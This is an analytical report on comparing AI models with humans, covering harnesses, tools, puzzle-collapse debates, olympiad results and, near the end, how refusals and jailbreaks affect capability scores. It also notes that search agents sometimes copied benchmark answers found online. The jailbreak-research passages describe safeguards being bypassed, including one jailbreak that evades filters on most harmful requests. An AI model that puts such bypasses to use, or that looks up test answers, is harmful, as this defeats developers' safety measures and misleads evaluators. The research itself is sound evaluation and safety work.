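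Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness may well reveal a real weakness in judging what it will need later. The harness gives the model notice that its reply will carry over to the next turn, and defenders can argue that an intelligent person who knew they were about to forget everything would write very careful notes. This weakness matters to anyone who must use the model through a minimal interface, but the human baseline has no score for people working with amnesia. The Standard harness is better suited to comparing models with one another, since they all get the same interface, though it may still favour models that happen to write longer notes.

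The argument from memory does not extend to harnesses such as Tycho. The foundation gave human testers no method for analysing the games, and a tester who had received one would have had an advantage over the others. By Chollet's standard, the engineers' work on the method counts as preparation. Lehmann and Vahdati make the same point about progress. If people must study each failure and redesign the software, the improvement is in the engineers' understanding, which they then transfer to the system by hand.

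The researchers therefore asked models to do the engineering. Each model built its own harness for the games from a nearly empty workspace, then revised it twice without human help, using feedback from five public games. The researchers scored the harnesses on the other twenty. Opus 5's final harnesses averaged 40%, while Tycho scored 100% with the same model and reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's scored between 92.6% and 97.6%. A human engineer can therefore add little to Astra's score but may account for much of Opus 5's.

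Even the gap for Opus 5 may be partly due to memory. Its self-built harnesses relied mainly on code it had written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game. Tycho made roughly 600 to 1,060 calls and kept the full history of play available. The engineers may have contributed mainly by deciding to keep a good record and call the model often. Lehmann and Vahdati acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of human guidance.

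The models were also bad at improving what they had built. Across 27 attempts, two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games that supplied feedback, but by only 2.8 points on the others (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). No model kept its old version, even when the old one was better. So a model may be able to write a good harness but not reliably learn from the harness's failures, as a person starting an unfamiliar job would have to learn from theirs.

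The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that researchers applied from outside, and companies later trained it into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would also be built into models, and some evidently have been. In September, ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, which resembles what Tycho's designers had asked of Opus 5. If a model uses such a method unprompted on a game it has never seen, the method is part of the model's own ability, wherever the idea came from. But if the developer trained the model on thousands of similar games, the foundation's worry about preparation applies again, and comparing harnesses can't settle it.

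### Evidence that would decide the point

The most informative test of the Opus 5 harnesses would be to freeze the software and run it on private games its designers have never seen. A harness that mainly restores memory should help about as much on those as on the public games, while one that contains knowledge of particular games should lose much of its advantage. Testing the software in another field as well would be better still. AVO already provides some evidence of transfer between fields, since most of it came from work on chip software, though NVIDIA built a new interface for the games.

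Researchers could also keep the harness and change the model. If a weak model improves as much as a strong one, the software is probably solving much of the task, just as the replay harness solves all of it. Lehmann and Vahdati tried a small version of this and found that harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol were not enough to make weaker models in the same family, Terra and Luna, succeed, so those harnesses evidently did not contain the solutions.

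Removing one component at a time would help separate the effects of memory and strategy within a single system. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares a fixed harness with one that can update only its memory and one that can also change its skills and tools. It reports clear benefits on the puzzle games from letting the software adapt. Repeating the comparison on private games, with several runs of each version, could show how much of the benefit comes from memory alone.

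The results lack a comparison with people working under similar limits. The foundation could have new testers play under a setup like the Standard harness, with a fresh player taking over after each move and seeing only the recent grids and the previous players' notes. Team scores close to 48% would suggest that memory loss does little to explain a model's low score, while scores close to zero would make Astra's 62.7% look remarkable.

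## Whether tools count, and whether the humans should have them

A harness that only restores a model's memory lets the model build on its own earlier work. A tool can do part of the work for the model, so a score achieved with tools may or may not be evidence of reasoning, depending on which part the tool did.

### What each tool contributes

A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes. To count the primes below a million this way, the model has to choose a method and express it exactly in code, and the computer then carries out the steps. A right answer is good evidence that the model can plan the calculation, but no evidence that it could do the calculation itself. A calculator similarly carries out a single sum for the model.

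Web search supplies knowledge that the model lacks. A model that looks up the habitat of an obscure beetle shows only that it can search and read. Many hard questions also require combining several facts, and the model still has to do that itself unless some page already contains the whole argument. An OpenAI executive wrongly credited GPT-5 with solving open Erdős problems when it had found existing solutions by searching.

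A proof checker such as Lean rejects wrong proofs but doesn't supply a plan or facts. A system that finds a correct proof once in a thousand tries can use the checker to submit only that one. The system deserves credit for producing the proof, but its success doesn't show that the model could have picked it out without the checker.

Even without tools, a model can use the text it writes before answering as scratch paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people keep track of a board game on paper in much the same way. People taking the same test should therefore have at least pencil and paper.

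### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Anthropic tests its models on it with and without tools. The Mythos Preview scores below come from a summary of that model's results titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the Mythos 5 scores come from a list in Hacker News' *System Card*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
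|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

With this many questions, the standard error of a score is about one point, so chance cannot explain the gains from tools. But even without tools, both models scored roughly nine-tenths as high as they did with them.

The scores don't show which tool helped. For Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant web search, fetching pages and running code. The model could also summarise its work every 50,000 tokens and continue, up to 3 million tokens. This large token budget may have helped by itself, as a larger one did when McFadyen and colleagues ran the same exam.

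Claims about the best score on the exam can be confusing for the same reason. According to the video-call company Zoom, the official ranking leaves out systems that use tools, so Zoom keeps its own *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

A knowledge exam can understate how much feedback from a checker helps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that a program can verify. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles when it had to answer directly, and 30% of a smaller set of 30 when it could check its progress and correct itself. With extended thinking, most of this advantage disappeared. On 84 puzzles, the model solved 28.6% directly and 33.3% with repeated checking. The checker had mostly been making up for thinking that the model could do itself.

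### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a dispute over whether a test of reasoning should forbid tools. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
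- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move and could not run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and eventually fell to zero. On River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee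 and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about 10 tokens to write out, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only about 12 disks. Some models also stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give exact rates.

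Apple's revised paper drops the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Its main result still holds, because eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) divided the Tower of Hanoi into short stages so that Gemini 2.5 Pro never had to write a long answer. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. But when given only solvable versions of River Crossing, it solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The reply was therefore largely right about River Crossing and only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

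### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *L* moves without a mistake is *p*^*L*. With *p* = 99.73%, the model solves the puzzle with seven disks 71% of the time, eight disks 50%, nine disks 25%, ten disks 6%, and eleven disks less than 1%. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the chance of solving the puzzle falls sharply even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

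*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. Models had to write the first *c* moves for ten disks, with the labels randomly shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as *c* rose, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulated. The paper concludes that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning.

Slips cannot explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would make a mistake in the first 50 moves equally likely with either number of disks. In River Crossing, the model went wrong after about four moves. The Tower of Hanoi has a mechanical rule for the next move, while River Crossing requires the player to look ahead, so some of those failures were probably failures to plan.

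Later models get further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded on about 80% of all attempts and solved logic problems up to the sixth level. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of the Tower of Hanoi. Most models failed every Sudoku. The average success rate fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

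Utsho and colleagues infer that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly. But they also approximate the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi as *p*^*L*, which collapses abruptly even when the rate of slips is constant. The shape of the curve alone therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

### Letting the model write code

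Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam. A student could use software to find an integral, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands integration. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. This is a good objection to Lawsen's test, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could write the program from memory.

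Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, used randomly generated problems, which no model is likely to have seen. A hidden formula turns a string of bits into a single bit, *y*, by adding up terms and keeping only whether the total is odd or even:

*y* = *a*₁*M*₁ + *a*₂*M*₂ + … + *a*_*g* *M*_*g* + *M*_(*g*+1)  (mod 2)

Each *a* is a bit that switches one term on or off, and each *M* is the product of three bits chosen from twelve others. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs. It must identify which of 220 possible sets of three bits makes up the next term. The method is simple. The solver calculates the known terms for each example, removes them from the output, and finds the three bits that all equal 1 whenever the remainder is 1. With 127 known terms, roughly half of them switched on,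 this takes about 2,000 small multiplications.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors cut short four more of Sol's runs at 255 terms.)

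Koplow and colleagues also tested two small Qwen models to see whether writing the program helped by itself. After each model had solved one step with code, the researchers left its working program in view, turned off the interpreter and set the next step. The models could not carry out the program's method in text. Their accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise did not improve it.

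These results make the collapse look mainly like a failure of execution. They also explain why the models in Apple's study gained nothing from being told the method, since those models may already have known it. Shojaee and colleagues had asked how a model that cannot reliably perform a sequence of steps could write complex code. The larger models did write such code, and at 127 terms they failed almost every time without an interpreter and almost never with one.

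Execution still matters if the claim is that a model reasons well *unaided*, because a model that cannot follow a long chain of steps may also miss an error in the middle of a long argument. But people would also do badly at 2,000 multiplications in their heads, and would need time and care even on paper. Without human scores on the same task, a model's failure does not show that it reasons below human level.

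### From formal proofs to contestants' rules

The International Mathematical Olympiad has human scores to compare with those of AI systems. Contestants, who must be under 20, attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without computers. In three years, AI systems went from needing special conditions to competing under nearly the same conditions as the human contestants.

In 2024, a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. It needed two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and for most of them the system wrote proofs that Lean could check. The contestants had no such checker and much less time, so the result did not show that the system reasoned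 as well as a silver medallist.

A version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal result. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that both worked within the time limit and in ordinary language, whereas earlier systems had used a programming language. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

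About 10% of contestants won gold that year, according to Dawn, and five of them had perfect scores. Both models failed the sixth problem, which was about tiling a 2025 by 2025 grid. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on that problem and only six solved it completely. So the models matched gold medallists but not the best contestants.

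In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the olympiad. Xiaohongshu said that no language model had achieved one before under the official judging, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores (NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*).

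In the same number of hours, a model can write far more than a student and explore several approaches at once, so equal time does not quite mean an equal amount of thinking. Still, more time would not automatically let a contestant solve the problems, and the models had to judge their own proofs. Solving such problems took a proof checker and days of computation in 2024, but neither a year later. A score that depends on a tool may therefore reasonably predict what later models will do without it.

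### Finding the answers online

A model with web access can also find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. A search may return an address that contains the benchmark's name, which reveals that the question comes from a test. It may return material about the question that narrows the possible answers. Or it may return the answer, which the model then only has to copy.

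*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On about 3% of questions, search agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That is less than half a point across the whole test, which suggests that copying from this site would explain little of the 5 to 8 points that Anthropic's models gained from tools. The total effect may be larger, because the researchers found signs that answers were leaking from other sites too, and newer agents search for longer.

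When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another Claude model read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. This rule is slightly harsh, since Mythos Preview might have answered correctly without looking, but a reviewing model may also miss cases in which a page hinted at the answer.

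### Four comparisons

Either side of a comparison between a model and a person can have tools or go without, which gives four combinations.

| Model | Person | If the model does better | If the person does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | No tools | It is better at these problems unaided | The person is better unaided |
| Tools | Tools | It would do this work better | The person would do this work better |
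| Tools | No tools | The tools may explain the result | The model falls short even with help |
| No tools | Tools | Strong evidence for the model | The tools may explain the result |

The two comparisons in which only one side had tools are informative only when the side without them wins. DeepMind's 2024 system had a proof checker and the students did not, so its medal-level score was weak evidence about reasoning. But its failure on two problems was good evidence that it was not yet as good as the best students. GPQA gave non-experts web access, so a model that beats them from memory does so despite a disadvantage.

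Taking tools away from both sides is fairest when the problems require little specialised knowledge, as at the olympiad. It is less fair on Humanity's Last Exam, because a model has absorbed much of what people have published, which puts a person without search at a disadvantage in knowledge. To compare reasoning on that exam, evaluators should let the people look things up, even when the model is not allowed to.

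Giving tools to both the model and the people is the natural choice for questions about employment, because accountants don't work without spreadsheets. But many professionals now also use chatbots. An evaluator who bans chatbots keeps those people from working as they normally would, while one who allows them is comparing a model with a person assisted by a model. A win for the person might then only show that people and models work well together.

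The proofs of autumn 2026 also belong in the row where both sides have tools. Mathematicians can use Lean too, so the Riemann proof can be compared with what they had achieved using every tool available.

### Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

The comparisons so far assume that one can tell where a thinker ends and a tool begins. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. In their view, if a process outside the head would count as thinking if it happened inside, we should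 count it as thinking outside too.

Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is always at hand, he consults it easily, he trusts what it contains, and he wrote the entries because he had once accepted them. A code interpreter comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for a chatbot that always has one, since the model writes the programs itself and normally relies on the results. Web search meets them less well, because the pages contain other people's claims, which the model has not accepted before and ought to examine before trusting.

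Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the best-known objection, which is that the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a calculation, but the pencil does none of the thinking. Defenders reply that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because of the job it does, not merely because he is connected to it. The critics answer that the notebook does a different job, since human memory links, reshapes and loses what it stores in ways that no notebook does.

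Resolving the debate over the extended mind would not settle whether chatbots reason at human level. If a reliable interpreter is part of the model's mind, then a mathematician's paper and software are part of the mathematician's mind, and a fair test must let both use their tools. The reasoning would then belong to the model and its interpreter together, not to the language model alone. If Adams and Aizawa are right, a test of the thinker alone should exclude both sets of tools.

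### Evidence that would decide the point

The most direct evidence would come from running all four comparisons on the same new problems, with the same time limits and with people who have practised using the tools. Evaluators should add one tool at a time. A model mainly lacked reliable execution if code alone accounts for most of its gain on a hard exam, and knowledge if search alone does.

Researchers could also give the same tool to models of different strengths, as with harnesses. In Koplow and colleagues' test, two small Qwen models used the same code interpreter. The larger model often needed only one run of code while the smaller needed several rounds of corrections, a difference that came from the models rather than the tool.

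For long puzzles, evaluators can record which kind of mistake a model makes first. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and requires them to write down every move and the resulting position. A model that picks the wrong move has misapplied the strategy, while one that picks the right move but writes the wrong position has lost track of the board. People could do the same task on paper. If they mostly lost track of the board at similar puzzle lengths, the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found would be a poor reason to deny that models reason. If people instead slowed down, checked their work and finished, the models would lack something that people have.

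If search is allowed, evaluators could write questions whose answers appear nowhere online, or restrict both people and models to a copy of the web saved before the questions were written. Any gain from searching would then come from finding relevant facts and combining them.

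## What a jailbroken model's score shows

Developers add safeguards to make a model do worse on certain requests, so a default release can score badly on dangerous subjects even when the model could answer correctly. Both refusals and filters can lower a score. OpenAI describes filters on GPT-5.6 Sol that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. An examiner may mark the partial answer wrong, even if the model would have finished it correctly.

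Refusals can reduce a model's score to zero. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested the model on long-answer questions about how people create biological threats. Experts score about 20% on this test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure how much biology it knew.

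### How to score a refusal

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions on a sensitive subject. It refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its score is 45% if the examiner counts refusals as wrong, or 75% (45 out of 60) if the examiner leaves them out. Suppose a jailbreak then gets the model to answer all 100 questions but reduces its accuracy by 8%. Its score is now 75% × 0.92, or 69%.

All three scores are for the same model. If human experts averaged 60% on the test, the model would be below expert level by the first score and above it by the other two. The 45% is what an ordinary user would get from the model, and the 75% is an estimate of what the model can do.

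The estimate assumes that the refused questions are no harder for the model than the rest. This may be false, since the most dangerous questions may also be the most specialised. If the model could have answered only half of the refused questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole test would be 65%, and the same jailbreak would bring it to about 60%. Without any assumption, the examiner knows only that the model's accuracy lies between 45% (if it would have got all 40 wrong) and 85% (if it would have got all 40 right). In general, a model that refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right has an accuracy between

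(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*

The gap between these limits is *r*, so the more a model refuses, the less the test reveals.

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from biotechnology, found that refusals made it hard to compare two models on a test of molecular biology methods. A pre-release OpenAI model answered every question, scored 56.2% and beat all the human experts who had taken the test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but scored higher than the OpenAI model on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong would put Claude below 50% even if all its answers were right. Leaving them out would put it ahead of the OpenAI model, but perhaps only because it had answered the easier questions. A fairer comparison would score both models on the questions that Claude answered.

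Models also differ in how often they refuse. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusal rates on biology questions that models should decline varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models. A ranking that counted refusals on questions like these as wrong answers would mostly measure how cautious the models were.

Refusals also lower scores outside biology. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on one that it refused entirely. The main results count refusals as zero, which the paper says describes a model as deployed. Leaving refusals out describes how a model performs when it is willing to do the task.

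Some refusals are hard to detect. In one of the nine tests, the model had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. An automatic search for refusals would miss these corrections and count them as failed attempts to persuade. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Models that declined most often tended to be the most persuasive when they did comply, so the usual scoring partly reversed the order of ability in this test.

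They recommend reporting refusals separately from success. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, also separates a model's knowledge, its tendency to refuse and the harmfulness of its answers. A single number cannot distinguish a model that knows a great deal but refuses nearly everything from one that refuses most requests but gives dangerous help on the few it answers.

### The jailbreak tax

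If refusals hide what a model can do, the obvious remedy is to get past them. But a jailbreak changes the prompt, and the change may affect the answer as well as the decision to give one. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

jailbreak tax = (*A*₀ − *A*_J) / *A*₀

*A*₀ is the model's accuracy when it answers freely, and *A*_J is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. In the example above, accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, which is a drop of 6 percentage points and a tax of (75 − 69)/75, or 8%. Studies of jailbreaks report both kinds of figure.

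Early work mostly ignored this loss. Researchers often claimed that their jailbreaks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but many counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many of these answers were vague or incoherent. They proposed grading each answer by how specific and convincing it was, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

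score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal scores zero. An answer with no useful content also scores zero. This method and several older ones were compared with the judgements of human graders on 1,361 answers. Searching for the typical wording of a refusal, and counting everything else as a success, overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the new method.

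A low score under this formula could mean that the model partly refused or that the jailbreak made it less able. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments on 37 jailbreaks. In one, they used the jailbreaks to ask forbidden questions of a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. In the other, they used them to ask GPT-4o harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. Any change in the scores therefore had to come from a change in ability. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

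Models graded the answers to the forbidden questions, and a model may mark a confident but wrong answer as correct. To measure how much a jailbreak reduces accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers and a version of the model that answers them without a jailbreak. Truly dangerous questions rarely have known answers, since checking a weapon design takes an expert and publishing the answer would be reckless.

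Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved this by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to decline mathematics or biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers they could mark. They could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded school arithmetic questions to be about subjects such as bombs, which the model's existing safeguards led it to refuse. To rule out errors caused by the odd wording, they kept only the questions that the model could solve when they replaced the dangerous subjects with harmless ones such as unicorns.

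The losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One model that normally solved 93.9% of school mathematics problems lost 91% of its accuracy, which would leave it solving about 8%. Some of the wrong answers looked cooperative. One jailbroken model explained its working in detail but gave a difference of 7 kilograms where the right answer was 20. Someone checking only for refusals would have counted this as a success.

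Training the models to refuse did not cause the losses in accuracy. After that training, the models did about as well as before on other subjects, and at least one way of getting them to answer restored their full accuracy. How often a jailbreak worked was not clearly related to how much it lowered accuracy.

However, the formula compares the model's normal accuracy on all the questions with its jailbroken accuracy on only those it answered. Some of the jailbreaks produced answers to fewer than a fifth of the questions. The formula understates the tax if those questions were easier than the rest, and overstates it if they were harder. This is the same problem as with the 40 refused questions, and calculating both accuracies on the same questions solves it.

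The tax also doesn't measure how often the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that gets answers to half of the questions without reducing accuracy produces as many correct answers as one that gets answers to all of them but halves the accuracy. In the first case, the answers reflect the model's full ability, and further attempts might overcome the remaining refusals. In the second, the jailbreak has made the answers worse, so they understate the model's ability, and reducing refusals would not fix that.

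### Why stronger models lose less

If jailbreaks always made models much less accurate, safeguards would offer some protection even when they failed. Nikolić and colleagues found some support for this, since jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, as in one with 8 billion. A year later, a larger study of more recent models reached the opposite conclusion.

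In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked the company's actual safeguards. The questions were harmless ones that the models would normally answer. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the model to work through a question and kept the best result. They did the same without a jailbreak, so both scores approximate the best that this kind of prompting could achieve.

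When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The table gives each model's accuracy without a jailbreak and its average accuracy across the jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazard-related biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
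| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The loss averaged 7.7% but varied widely between tests. Opus lost about a quarter of its accuracy on DNA cloning but an average of only 3.5% on the other four tests. The cloning test has just 33 questions, so each one is worth 3 points and the exact loss is uncertain. But even a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous year, without a jailbreak on every test.

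The researchers found that stronger models were better at recovering the original question from the altered prompt. This may also help explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no such improvement. A model that is better at recovering the question will lose less accuracy if a jailbreak only makes the question harder to read, but even a model that reads perfectly will get the question wrong if the jailbreak removes or distorts information that the answer depends on. The two studies used different jailbreaks and different models, so their results can both be right.

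The two studies also calculated accuracy slightly differently. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by the total number of questions in the test, so a question that the model refused under a jailbreak would count as wrong. Nikolić's group left such questions out. Zhu's losses would be the same or smaller under Nikolić's formula.

Jailbreaks tended to lower scores more on tests that require reasoning than on tests of recall. The researchers estimated how much reasoning a test requires by comparing a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it could work through the question. The difference was about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, the average loss from jailbreaking was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Dealing with the jailbreak may use up some of the capacity the model needs for the problem, and a small early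 mistake may then spoil the later steps, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Five tests are too few to establish the pattern, as the researchers acknowledge, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fits it only loosely. It lost 5.5% on GPQA Diamond but more on the virology test, where reasoning helps much less. In the earlier study, harder mathematics did not lead to larger losses either. A jailbreak therefore does not necessarily ruin a model's reasoning while sparing its memory.

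Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary experiment, an agent had to complete open-ended biology projects by searching, giving work to other copies of itself and writing up the result. The researchers used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 so that any drop in score would come from the jailbreaks, not from refusals. Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score by 40% on average, to about 35%, though one lowered it by less than 2% and another by more than 75%.

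These jailbreaks were designed for single questions, and the researchers adapted them to long projects themselves. The agent followed the adapted instructions for only part of each run, and a real monitor would have noticed the parts where it didn't. Someone who designed a jailbreak for agents might do much better. The 40% loss is good evidence that a small loss on exam questions doesn't guarantee a small loss on a long project, but it is not an estimate of how much a skilled attacker would lose.

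The main study is also limited to one company's models, and it assumes that accuracy losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current filters, so the average includes many attacks that would fail in practice. The jailbreaks that do get past the filters matter more for safety, and one evaded them on at least 92% of a small set of harmful requests while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. The researchers therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Anthropic would benefit if jailbreaks did make its models less capable, so its own researchers' finding that they may not is more credible than the opposite finding would have been.

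### Jailbroken, helpful-only and fine-tuned versions

A developer can find out what its model can do by testing a helpful-only version instead of jailbreaking it. Anyone with an open model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and can also train it on the subject of the test. These approaches measure slightly different things.

| Version tested | Who can test it | Why the score may be too low | Why the score may mislead in other ways |
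|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | Any user | The jailbreak may spoil the answers or leave some refusals | A careless grader may reward useless answers |
| Helpful-only | The developer | Better prompts or tools might raise it | Its training differs from the released model's |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | Anyone with the weights | Fine-tuning may damage the answers | Its training differs from the released model's |
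| Fine-tuned on the subject | Anyone with the weights, good data and enough computing power | The data may be poor | Training may have taught it something new |

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared open models before and after removing their refusals. The researchers, at the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how dangerous a model is in practice with a simple product:

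effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The researchers measured accuracy with harmless multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology. For each question, they took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so they got an answer even if the model would have written a refusal. Compliance was the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agreed to answer.

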